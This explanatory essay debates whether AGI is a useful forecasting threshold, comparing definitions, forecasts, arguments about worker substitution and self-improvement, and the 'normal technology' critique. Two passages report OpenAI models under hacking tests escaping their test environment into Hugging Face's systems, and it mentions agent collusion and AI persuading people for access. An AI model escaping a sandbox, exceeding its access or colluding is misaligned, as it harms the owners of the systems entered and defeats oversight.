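# Whether AGI is a meaningful threshold for forecasting AI

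## What AGI means and what a forecasting threshold has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, meaning those that need thinking rather than physical labour. People who use the term disagree about which tasks count, which people set the standard and what would prove that a system had reached AGI. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that sets out "levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out that the concept serves as a goal for AI companies, a prediction about where the technology is heading, and a marker for the point at which some researchers expect extreme risks.

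A forecaster who gives a year for AGI is treating it as a milestone, an event whose date can be forecast. Many people who quote the year also take AGI to be a threshold, a level of capability at which something else changes, such as the pace of research, the economy or the danger. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reports that some computer scientists and companies present AGI as such a threshold, while others call it little more than a marketing term. A milestone can be clear without being a threshold. For example, a computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, but little outside chess changed that year as a result.

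### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term is in a paper about arms races, Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud meant "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge. They could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military job, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They would not need to copy the brain or be conscious. He also doubted that they would stop at the human level. A machine with human intelligence would never tire, and its owners could copy it at will, so a machine that matched people would probably surpass them. He expected real systems to develop through unfamiliar forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

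Other people spread the term. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for a better title in "2002 or so". Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) dates the proposal to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Legg is a co-author, so the year may be his own recollection.

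The book's title needed a term for AI with greater breadth than narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, such as playing chess. Goertzel explains in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that "real AI" was too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. "Strong AI" was also in use, but Goertzel thought its opposite, "weak AI", was needlessly insulting to people who had built a rather strong chess player.

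The book's definition of AGI set no threshold. Goertzel and Pennachin described systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve new ones. Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Goertzel calling the human level "an arbitrary point". The term was meant to mark a contrast with narrow AI, but people have since had to use it as a threshold, and different groups have set that threshold at different levels.

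### What the definitions measure

Most definitions of AGI are based on behaviour, meaning what a system can do when given a task. Morris and colleagues report Legg's definition as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and note that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. They propose a grid that classifies systems by generality, the range of tasks they can do, and performance, measured against adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people fluent in English.

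Emerging AGI performs as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Competent AGI reaches "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" on most of them. Expert and Exceptional AGI reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and superintelligence outperforms everyone. In 2023 the team placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the Emerging level, and judged that Competent AGI was closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

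Two of their rules matter for forecasting. The first is to judge a system by its capabilities rather than its processes, so it need not think as people do. The second is to judge potential without requiring deployment, so a system qualifies once it can do the work, even if law or custom prevents it from doing any.

Economic definitions are in tension with that second rule. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This kind of definition is attractive because markets already put a price on work. Morris and colleagues object that some marks of intelligence have no clear price, and that economic value implies deployment, when a system might be able to do a job long before any firm uses it for that job.

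Other definitions ignore ability and consider only results. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a research organisation that tests AI systems, includes $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP among such definitions. METR's own working definition is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. A related idea, transformative AI, is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter history of these terms, traces it to Holden Karnofsky, then of the funder Open Philanthropy, who allowed that such AI might lack many human abilities. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's new principles deal less with a future AGI and more with the present.

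François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzle tests, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can reach any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The score then reflects what the developers put in. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, because the player had to learn the game with a mind that could have learned other things. The inference fails for a program that reached the same skill in another way. Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is learning new skills across a broad range.

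Chollet instead measures "skill-acquisition efficiency", which compares the skill a system gains over a range of tasks with what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. By this measure, if two systems end up equally skilled, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, accordingly defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". As a practical test, ARC Prize (2025) would declare AGI once nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

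The remaining family of definitions concerns inner workings and would require a system to have a mind like a person's. The best-known example is the philosopher John Searle's account of "strong AI", which Morris and colleagues quote: "the appropriately programmed computer really *is* a mind". They set it aside as impractical because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness. They also find some of this emphasis on inner workings in Gubrud's comparison with the brain. That seems a little unfair to Gubrud, who went on to write that what matters is whether a system can replace people in their tasks.

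Burnell and colleagues take a middle position. They divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), but score only what a system accomplishes in each, not how. The older idea persists in everyday use. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who speak of AGI now mean either superintelligence or something like a soul or consciousness.

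### How a forecast uses a milestone

To forecast an event properly, forecasters first need resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether it has happened. They then give the probability that it will have happened by each date. If T is the day a system first meets the criteria, the forecast is the curve F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which never falls as t increases. The "median" year quoted in headlines is the year in which F reaches one half.

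*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast it cites gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Once the forecast date has passed, judges use the criteria to decide whether the event happened, and the forecast is scored. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 would score 0.01 if it did not exist by then and 0.81 if it did. If the judges cannot agree on whether it exists, the forecast cannot be scored and the forecaster learns nothing from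 it.

Small choices in the criteria can move the date. The two DeepMind papers share several authors, yet Morris and colleagues compare machines with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The median mathematician is much better at checking a proof than the median adult, so a system could pass one standard years before the other. Morris and colleagues also don't fix the share of tasks that a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably short of all of them. Resolution criteria need a specific number, even if a research proposal doesn't. A system passes ARC Prize's practical test only when people search for counterexamples and find none, so the date also depends partly on how hard they look.

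Graded measures avoid the yes-or-no verdict, and two are now common in AI forecasting. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. A forecaster can turn either measure into a milestone by picking a number, such as a 50% time horizon of one working month. This makes it easier to judge whether the milestone has been reached, but it doesn't make the number a threshold, because nothing in particular has to change when a model reaches it.

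### Four questions to ask of AGI

Whether AGI can carry the weight that forecasters put on it depends on four questions:

1. Can people agree when it has happened?
2. Do its definitions come true at about the same time?
3. Does it arrive as a distinct step?
4. Does something important change when it arrives?

AGI could meet some of these requirements and fail others. Vague wording would do little harm if every reasonable definition were met within the same year. Aguilera Briones writes that DeepMind's levels, Chollet's learning efficiency and a third proposal based on the theory of psychological testing "are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities." The practical problem showed in September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived with its new model and Musser could reply that, by some older definitions, it had arrived years earlier.

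A distinct step in capability is also different from an important change. Capability could rise smoothly and still pass a point where a great deal changes in the world, just as water warms smoothly and still boils at a particular temperature. A sudden jump on some test, however, might change nothing outside the laboratory.

The first nuclear explosion meets all four criteria. The United States set off a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and witnesses didn't need a panel of judges to tell them it had worked. Even a rival's secret test could be detected. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days of the Soviet Union's first explosion in August 1949. A physicist might have defined the event as an explosive fission chain reaction, an engineer as a device far stronger than any chemical bomb, and a general as a weapon that could destroy a city. All three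 definitions were met within about three weeks, between the New Mexico test and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

The step was distinct because a chain reaction dies out below a critical mass and can grow explosively above it. The New Mexico device released energy equal to roughly 20,000 tons of TNT at a time when the heaviest conventional bombs weighed about ten tons, and a single aircraft could now do what had taken a fleet. But the nuclear stalemate that Gubrud describes required a second nuclear power and years of missile building, so even a very sharp threshold can have slow effects. jasmi.news argues that nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison for AGI, because a country either has them or does not, whereas AGI has no such sharp threshold.

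### Five positions

People who treat AGI as the pivotal threshold expect AI that can do all cognitive work to do AI research too, after which progress, wealth and danger could all grow much faster. Critics say AGI is not a milestone because no level of capability sets off sudden effects. They argue that a technology changes society through diffusion, its gradual spread into products, firms and daily practice. Some forecasters would keep a threshold but replace AGI with specific milestones, such as the automation of AI research, each with its own test. Scholars who see generative AI (systems that learn from large amounts of human-made text, images or code to produce more of it) as a cultural and social technology compare it with writing, print and markets, and deny that it is an early form of a human-like mind. Others regard generative AI as a different kind of intelligence, so far above people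 at some tasks and so far below them at others that "human level" may never describe it well.

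## The case for AGI as the pivotal threshold

People who treat AGI as the most important threshold think it will end AI's dependence on human workers. Every system so far has needed people for something, and the supply of people limits how much gets done. Once a system can do all the cognitive work, the limits become chips, electricity and the time experiments take. The four arguments for this view concern replacing workers, copying AI systems, automating AI research and giving society a common target, and each relies on a slightly different definition of AGI.

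### Shane Legg's three levels

Shane Legg, now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, had no exact definition in mind when he proposed the term. He recalls in MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind wants to define what counts as artificial general intelligence* (2023) that he was "thinking of it more as a field of study, rather than an artifact". Once companies were promising to build an AGI, he thought people had to be much more specific.

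DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg now uses a scale with three levels. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond full AGI. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later.

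Legg also proposed a test in which a system must first pass all the typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system must then search for months without finding a weak point. This resembles ARC Prize's practical test, but it sets a minimum effort for the search. The search also delays the verdict, so if a laboratory finished a minimal AGI in late 2027, judges couldn't confirm it until some time in 2028.

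On 25 November 2026, Legg said that minimal AGI before 2028 was more likely than not. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that he raised his estimate from 50% to 65% amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics. Days earlier, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had published a proof, produced with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof passed several independent technical checks within a week, but the institute that offers a prize for a proof had not yet accepted it.

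Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be odd evidence for minimal AGI, because Legg assigns such rare feats to full AGI. Minimal AGI depends on whether a system can do ordinary things without gaps, so a model could do much of what defines full AGI and still not qualify as minimal AGI.

### Replacing the whole worker

The substitution argument starts from the difference between a tool that does part of a job and a system that does all of it. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report, and a program takes over nine of them at almost no cost. The analyst can now write ten reports in the time one used to take, but the firm still has to recruit, pay and wait for an analyst. If the program takes over all ten hours, the firm can run as many copies as it can afford.

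If a system does a share s of the work, output per person rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). That factor is 10 when s is 90%, 100 when s is 99%, and grows without limit as s approaches 100%. At 100%, output no longer depends on the number of people. The last few tasks therefore matter out of proportion to the time they take. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, predicts that the tasks that still need people will become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too.

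By the same formula, much can change before the threshold. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies each analyst's output by ten, and a firm might dismiss most of its analysts long before it could dismiss them all. Genewein and colleagues also think falling prices will probably turn the work today's systems can do into a commodity, even if the best systems stop improving. They call this "cognitive industrialization", and it doesn't require AGI.

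The substitution argument needs a definition of AGI based on whole jobs. One version, debated by readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts a system as AGI if it is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with a separate forecast for when AI will actually be doing half of them. Legg's minimal AGI may fall short of this, because most people can't audit a company's accounts. But most people could probably learn some skilled job, so whether minimal AGI is enough for the argument depends on whether the tasks that people typically perform include learning a trade.

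Genewein and colleagues consider a much stricter standard, which they call "human obsolescence". A system meets it when working with a large group of people makes its performance little or no better. They decide against using it to define superintelligence, partly because people would still have to direct such a system towards results they value. Employers wouldn't wait for a system to meet this standard. A firm may replace an employee who could still improve the machine's work a little, if the improvement is worth less than the salary.

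### Copies, speed and shared learning

Every human expert needs years of training, but the owners of a digital system can copy its program along with everything it has learned, so they pay for the training only once, however many copies they make. Genewein and colleagues list related advantages of digital systems, which can take in several books in seconds, run faster on better hardware, move between computers, and stop and restart without losing anything.

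Identical copies of an AI system can also pool what they learn. Each copy calculates from its own experience how its weights should change, and all the copies can then apply the average of those changes. But a system sometimes can't learn to make a decision itself just from a record of what another agent saw and did.

A million copies of an AGI that each thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped working would do roughly 44 million years of full-time human work every year, since a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

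Whether anyone could run that many copies depends on computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms, by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years.

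Even if spending stopped growing, they think the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Isshiki's (2026) Japanese guide to the report's routes and bottlenecks highlights a related thought experiment in which the underlying models stop improving at AGI and the world can run only 1,000 of them at first. If that number grew tenfold a year, the world could run 100 million five years later.

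These figures extend the trends of the past decade for another five or ten years, and Genewein and colleagues point out reasons they may not hold. More advanced systems may need far more computing per copy, and laboratories may use much of the new computing for research. Copies of one system also tend to share its faults, so a million copies may be worth much less than a million people of equal skill. Engineers checking a bridge design, for example, will make different mistakes and catch some of each other's, but copies of one program may all miss the same flaw.

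The scale argument requires expert performance but little generality. A million copies of an AI system that excelled at chemistry would transform the field even if the system couldn't do unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday. Copies of a system with an average adult's abilities would be less useful unless they could learn specialities. Genewein and colleagues expect they could, because an owner could train one copy as a specialist and then duplicate it.

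Large numbers can also matter well below AGI. In July 2026, several OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 operations in four and a half days. According to Isshiki, the company concluded that the methods were ordinary but the scale was unusual.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can together do more than any single model. If they are right, large numbers of copies would help produce AGI, and the effects of scale would build up before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

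### AI that does AI research

AI research is a cognitive task, so a system that can do every cognitive task can do AI research. The number and skill of human researchers now limit how fast AI improves. Once AI can do their work, laboratories could add researchers by adding computers, and the improved systems might then do the research even better. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Whether it would keep speeding up depends on how quickly further discoveries become harder to make.

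Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation who was previously head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, made this argument in a series of public lectures in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he expects capabilities to grow much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that are much faster than the best people and better at almost everything. In his account, the third argument therefore supplies the conditions for the second.

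*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes a claim by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so the models will clearly be intelligent enough to "automate all of AI research". But tasks can be hard in different ways, and a model that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics may still be unable to do AI research. A computer can check each line of a formal proof, so a model can find out quickly whether a step works. To test an idea for training a better model, a laboratory may have to run expensive hardware for weeks and then interpret an unclear result. Wang himself names experimentation as one of the remaining gaps.

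This argument requires a system to have the skill of a good AI researcher and almost nothing else. Minimal AGI doesn't guarantee that skill, because most people can't do AI research. The report by Genewein and colleagues has a similar problem. It uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, but equates this with the "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues, which is measured against skilled adults. An AI laboratory could use a system as good as the median AI researcher, but would have little use for one that only matched the median adult.

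A system could do excellent AI research and still fail at many ordinary tasks. AI progress might then speed up before AGI had arrived by any definition that requires generality.

### The routes from AGI to superintelligence

The threshold view would be much weaker if AI stopped improving at the human level. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay published on 19 November by Google DeepMind's new institute, sets out four ways AI could continue to superintelligence.

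Genewein and colleagues set a high bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because otherwise the experts could in principle build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

One route is to keep using larger models, more training data and more computing for each question, though good data may run short and each increase may bring a smaller gain. Another is a new kind of AI that overcomes the weaknesses of today's models. According to a summary by the Russian technology site iXBT, Genewein says today's models are weak at continuing to learn and at inventing truly new concepts. A third route is to join millions of AGIs into collectives, as companies and scientific fields join people, though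 errors could spread or the agents could collude. The last is recursive self-improvement, which could stall if a system misjudges whether its own changes are improvements.

Laboratories can pursue all four at once, so Genewein thinks that restricting one, such as the computing used for training, might not prevent superintelligence. He also thinks that making AGI faster and more numerous might be enough to produce some forms of superintelligence, though it wouldn't guarantee every ability.

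According to the longer report, progress is unlikely to stop exactly at the human level. Isshiki explains that stopping there would take several bottlenecks that no one could get past, because many copies working together could still outperform people after individual models had stopped improving. The report concludes, with low confidence, that AI will most likely either stall before AGI or move fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. It doesn't rule out a much faster transition through self-improvement.

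If this is right, a great deal lies beyond AGI, as the threshold view requires, but AGI becomes a point that progress passes through. Genewein and colleagues write that the idea of "a single transformative step change" when AGI arrives could be inaccurate, and that a series of changes may be a better picture. Legg can agree with this and still give a date for minimal AGI, but the date would mark a stage in a longer period of change.

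### A shared target

Even people who expect no sudden change may want a common name for what they are preparing for. Laboratories, governments and forecasters can't easily plan together if each has a different system in mind. That confusion was one reason Legg wanted a more precise definition of AGI in 2023.

Google DeepMind has since set up an institute to study what comes after AGI, which the company thinks is close. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, its work will range from safety to how everyone can share in the growth that AI brings. One of its essays covers economic policy for AGI. If economists and safety researchers expect AGI at around the same time, they can at least plan their work on the same schedule.

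A target can be useful without being a threshold, as climate policy shows. In 2015 governments agreed in Paris to hold global warming well below 2°C. Nothing in particular happens at exactly 2°C, but ministries, engineers and investors could use the number to plan for the same goal.

Of the four arguments, the one about coordination needs the least exact definition of AGI. Minimal AGI would probably be exact enough, since officials and the public can understand it without knowing how a model works. However, AGI has no shared record that everyone can check, as temperature does. In their essay from the same institute, Bratton and colleagues expect societies of agents rather than the one general-purpose mind that other people picture. A regulator who prepared to license a single powerful model might have no rule for a network of a million weaker ones.

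### When a vague boundary is still a boundary

Tyler Cowen, an economist, told an audience at Google DeepMind in July 2026 that he fully accepted the idea of very powerful AI but wasn't convinced that AGI was well defined. He describes it as "a continuum rather than a discrete point" in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ran into the same problem in 2023, when an interviewer asked him when AI would reach something like human level. He began his answer with "It depends on the thresholds", according to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*.

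Defenders of the threshold can reply that a vague boundary doesn't by itself discredit the category, because many real transitions have vague boundaries. No particular minute separates night from day, yet the difference is real and people can plan around it. Historians disagree by decades about when the Industrial Revolution began, but hardly any conclude that it never happened.

Genewein and colleagues give this reply a mathematical basis in a measure of intelligence that Legg devised with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It takes every task that a computer could in principle simulate and adds up how well an agent does on them:

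Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, and V is the reward the agent can expect to earn on that task. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Υ is the agent's total score. These scores form a continuum. Genewein and colleagues say they don't need to mark the exact scores at which AGI and superintelligence begin, as long as the two are far apart.

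That answer is fair for a report about the distance between two levels, but a forecast with a date needs more. Legg's "before 2028" left about thirteen months from the day he said it, and reasonable judges could disagree by several years about when a system qualifies. The continuum can't resolve that disagreement, because no computer can calculate the Legg–Hutter score exactly. Genewein and colleagues also accept that real systems may be far above people on some tasks and below them on others, even if the ideal measure rises smoothly.

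Laws often set a sharp threshold on a gradual change. Many countries treat people as adults at 18, although nobody matures overnight, and this works because age is easy to verify with a birth certificate. A law that took effect at AGI would need a threshold that is as easy to verify, and Legg's test is harder to check than a person's age.

The comparison with daybreak is also weak because the effects people expect from AGI depend on different abilities. Light, warmth and morning traffic all follow sunrise, so any of them can usually serve as a sign that day has come. But replacing workers requires AI that can do whole jobs, providing expertise at scale requires expert skill, and speeding up progress requires research skill. If those abilities arrive years apart, a government that waits for AGI before preparing for automated AI research may start too late.

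## The case that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have worked together at Princeton University, argue in their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* that people who wait for AGI are waiting for the wrong kind of event. *At a glance*, a list of their writing that runs into 2026, still includes the essay among those that make up their overall framework.

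Their title combines two claims. The first is that nobody could tell for certain when a company had built AGI, which makes it a poor event to forecast. The second is that building AGI would have few immediate effects, so it isn't a threshold either. If both claims are true, businesses, governments and safety researchers have no reason to change their plans when a company announces AGI.

The essay applies a wider view introduced in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). That paper counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. The paper objects to treating AI as something like a separate species that will act on its own. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That would make it transformative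 AI, so he disagrees with the threshold view mostly about how suddenly the change comes and who controls it.

### Why AGI is unlike the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be hard to observe and slow to change anything. They accept that the atomic bomb was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project, but suspect that many people picture AGI in the same way, as something everyone will recognise and that will change the world at once.

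Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on the first point was the reception of o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025 that could search the web and run code while it worked through a problem. Tyler Cowen suggested that it was AGI, while others saw a small improvement with little practical use. They guess that the two groups had different jobs in mind. A model that is good at finding and summarising articles may still be unfit to book a trip, because a booking mistake costs money.

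They then imagine a system built like o3 but much more competent. It could play superhuman chess by downloading and running a chess program, and it would meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it, and it would probably fail at many real jobs. People could reasonably disagree about whether to call it AGI, and settling that question wouldn't help anyone decide what to do with the system.

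The reaction to o3 is good evidence that people can't agree on a date for AGI, but weaker evidence that AGI would stay unobservable, since people who disagree about a borderline system might agree about a much stronger one. If a system ran a large company alone for a year, few people would deny that it was generally intelligent. But that agreement could come years after the date a forecaster was trying to predict. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, people again disagreed about definitions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected.

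### Effects wait for diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor see four stages between a new model and a changed economy. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, start with new methods, such as large language models. Companies then turn the methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Next, early adopters find out what the products are good for. Finally, organisations and laws adapt, which can take longest because many people have to change together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are plain.

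A better model mainly speeds up the first stage. Medicine shows how little that can achieve by itself. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and twelve to test on patients. If AI made the discovery a hundred times faster, the whole process would still take just over twelve years, a speed-up of only 1.25. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: if a process spends a share p of its time on steps that become k times faster, the whole process becomes

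1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. With p at 20%, even an infinitely fast AI can't get past 1.25.

The argument that AI will replace whole workers uses the same arithmetic. Defenders of the threshold look at what happens as p approaches 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that in most fields p won't get there soon, because the remaining steps involve patients, regulators and customers, and no laboratory can automate them. They don't treat these obstacles as permanent. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) says that analysis should start with identifying a bottleneck, such as clinical trials. Researchers could then ask whether computer simulation might replace some of the testing, or whether regulators could work differently. On this view, the timing of AI's effects depends partly on political choices, which a forecast of AGI leaves out.

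Some obstacles are technical. In his keynote, Narayanan distinguishes an AI agent's accuracy, or how often it succeeds, from its reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might complete the same seven tasks out of ten every time, and a firm could safely give it those seven. If it instead failed at any task three times in ten without warning, the firm couldn't leave it alone with any of them. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A forecaster who looked only at accuracy would have expected firms to hand over work much sooner than they safely could.

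Narayanan and Kapoor think that knowledge of how to build models spreads between countries within months, but that putting the models to good use takes decades. If the United States or China reached AGI six months before the other, it would gain little if its rival had better-trained workers and more firms ready to use the technology. A "Manhattan Project for AGI" would have no clear end point and wouldn't remove the obstacles that slow adoption.

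Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of transformative AI, debated Narayanan in the magazine *Asterisk* on whether AI progress has a speed limit. She argues that the AI industry itself will adopt AI with little delay. This objection is serious because an AI laboratory has few of the obstacles that slow a hospital. The laboratory's staff understand the tools, it owns the systems they work on, and it needs no regulator's permission to let a model write code. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports Anthropic's claim in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its own software.

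Narayanan accepts that software engineers and AI researchers have had to adapt first, so AI research may change quickly even if AI diffuses slowly elsewhere. Cotra's argument therefore weakens the claim that no capability could have sudden effects, because faster AI research could be one such effect, though it gives no reason to expect shorter clinical trials.

### Capability and power

Many people fear AGI because they think humans can't stay in control of AI beyond a certain level of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this confuses capability with power. Capability is how well a system performs a task, while power is how much it can change in the world, which depends on where people put it and what they let it do.

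They find both abilities and permissions in Dario Amodei's account of "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI. Amodei begins with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels. He then adds permissions, such as acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. A laboratory can measure the abilities, but not the permissions, by testing the model. The same model would be equally capable whether it ran on a computer with no outside connection or managed a company's bank account.

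If an AI system's power depends on its permissions, people can limit the power of even a very capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to have good business reasons not to use AI without oversight, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary. In the keynote, Narayanan said that if AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, the damage to human dignity and democracy would already be catastrophic, whether or not the systems had the right goals. He therefore wants to prevent that arrangement rather than rely on making it safe.

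The distinction is useful, but some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system good enough at finding security flaws can get into computers that nobody gave it access to, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A system good enough at persuasion could talk someone into giving it more access. So the argument also needs a claim about how far AI can surpass people at such skills.

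Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid move to superintelligence. He disagreed in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, where he argued that evolution in the African savannah never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think that human brains are near the limit of forecasting ability.

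In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that biology does not limit human performance. People today can do things their distant ancestors couldn't because they have learned more and have better tools, including AI. They also think forecasting differs from chess, where computing speed wins, because a modest calculation can extract most of the useful information in the available data.

Alexander compares AI with an unaided human brain, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI working alone with people who also have AI. Alexander is surely right that AI can surpass an unaided brain. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is better for judging who would stay in control, but it assumes that the people in charge of a dangerous system have tools about as good as the system. It also has to hold for every skill that could bring power, including hacking, but they made their prediction for only two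 skills.

### What is wrong with each kind of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI has many definitions because people care about the effects they expect it to have on the world, but a definition has to describe the system, and the two are only loosely linked. They sort the definitions into three families and find a fault in each.

Definitions based on impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter about outperforming people at valuable work, would identify something important. But whether AI meets them depends partly on the state of the world. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't and won't. Laboratories can't reproduce real workplaces well enough to find out in advance whether AI would meet such a definition. AI would therefore meet it only after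 being widely adopted, which is too late for the milestone to serve as a warning.

In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who has written a short book about AGI, finds another fault in economic definitions. He considers defining AGI as a system that can do 90% of economically important tasks, excluding physical work. Taken literally, he says, this definition has already been met several times, because people stop paying for a task once a machine does it cheaply, and then find new tasks. Printing made it unnecessary for monks to copy books by hand, and typesetters' work later became unnecessary too.

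The definition could instead use a fixed list of the tasks that were valuable in January 2025, but then a list made a year later would give "AGI" a different meaning. If the definition covered every task that might ever become valuable, nobody could test it without waiting decades to see what people chose to do. The fixed list is less of a problem for forecasters than Togelius suggests, because a question written in 2025 can keep its 2025 list until it resolves, as inflation statistics can use a fixed basket of goods. This lets forecasters score their predictions, though the result may matter less each year.

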